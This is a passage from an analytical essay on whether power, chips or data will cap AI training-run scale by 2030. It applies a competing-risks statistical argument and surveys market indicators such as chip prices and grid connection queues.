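A very low limit would be stronger evidence for data than for chips as the cause, because the range for data extends lower. But power would remain the most likely cause at all three sizes, so the limit's size would be only weak evidence of what caused it.

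Developers also make the binding ceiling harder to identify by planning around it. A company that expects to have 5 GW of power will not usually order chips that need 15 GW. By 2030 its power and chips should roughly match, so neither will look like the constraint, even if power limited the size of the chip order years earlier.

### Why more cases would not settle the dependence

Medical statisticians call a similar problem competing risks. A patient who dies of heart disease can't later die of cancer, so a study records only the first cause and its date. Anastasios Tsiatis proved in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* (1975) that no one can tell from such records whether the causes are independent, however many patients they cover.

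Run size takes the place of time here. Imagine 1,000 cases in which developers push until a ceiling stops them. In 500, power stops the run at 1e29 FLOP. In the other 500, chips stop it at 2e29. Nobody sees where the chip ceiling was in the first 500 cases, and at least three accounts fit the records equally well:

- It was at 1.1e29, so chips were scarcer when power was scarce.
- It was at 2e29, the same as in the other cases, so the two ceilings were independent.
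- It was at 2e30, so chips were plentiful when power was scarce.

The difference matters to anyone thinking of building power stations, because removing the power limit in those 500 cases would raise the run size by 10% in the first account, double it in the second, and multiply it by 20 in the third.

Tsiatis's proof builds an independent model to match any dependent one. Among the cases that get as far as size x, let hi(x) be the rate at which ceiling i stops runs there. Then construct new, independent ceilings with

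P(Xi > x) = exp(−∫ hi(t) dt), with the integral running up to x

These independent ceilings stop runs at the same sizes, for the same reasons and as often as the original ceilings do. The theorem assumes that two ceilings never bind at the same size. In the worked example, if the ceilings had perfect positive dependence, power would be recorded as the binding ceiling nearly every time. Independent ceilings would produce the same records if chips and data were far more plentiful than Epoch estimated.

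The result applies when the records are the only evidence. Separate evidence on the ceilings that didn't bind can show which of the three accounts is true. In 2030, that means measuring how much power, data or chip capacity was left over.

### Evidence on the ceilings that did not bind

| Evidence | Sign of a power shortage | Sign of a chip shortage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of new chips | Flat or falling, as buyers have nowhere to install them | Rising | Sellers may ration by waiting list instead of price |
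| Order backlogs | Long for turbines and transformers | Long for chips, memory and packaging | Buyers may order more than they need |
| Idle equipment | Chips waiting for electricity | Powered buildings waiting for chips | Installation takes time even without a shortage |
| Connection queues | Long, with finished sites in them | Short, or full of sites with no chips on order | Developers may apply for several sites and build at one |

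Chip rental prices are less useful than purchase prices for telling which ceiling is binding. A rented chip needs electricity as well as silicon, so a shortage of either would raise the rental price. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that rental prices had risen about 30% that year and attributed the rise mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic buying up capacity.

The gap between chips sold and chips running could help show whether power or chip production is the tighter limit. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Nobody measured that delay across the industry. The cloud company CoreWeave gave its installation time as about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by late that year, which suggests that its chips were not sitting idle for lack of power. If the delay grew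 across the industry while chip output kept rising, power would be the likelier constraint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use, which makes such comparisons easier.

The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of projects stalled in grid connection queues worldwide, but that total combines data centres with wind farms, solar farms and batteries that would add to supply. The IEA thinks better use of existing grids could allow up to 1,600 GW of these projects to connect in the near term. A count of completed data centres waiting for a connection would be a much better indicator of the power ceiling.

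Queues do give early warning. In the United States, requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, according to the 10 GW study. At that pace, a request filed after about May 2026 would still be in the queue at the end of 2030. Developers can avoid the queue by using their own generators, as xAI did at first for Colossus, but Epoch knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power when it wrote the study in October 2025.
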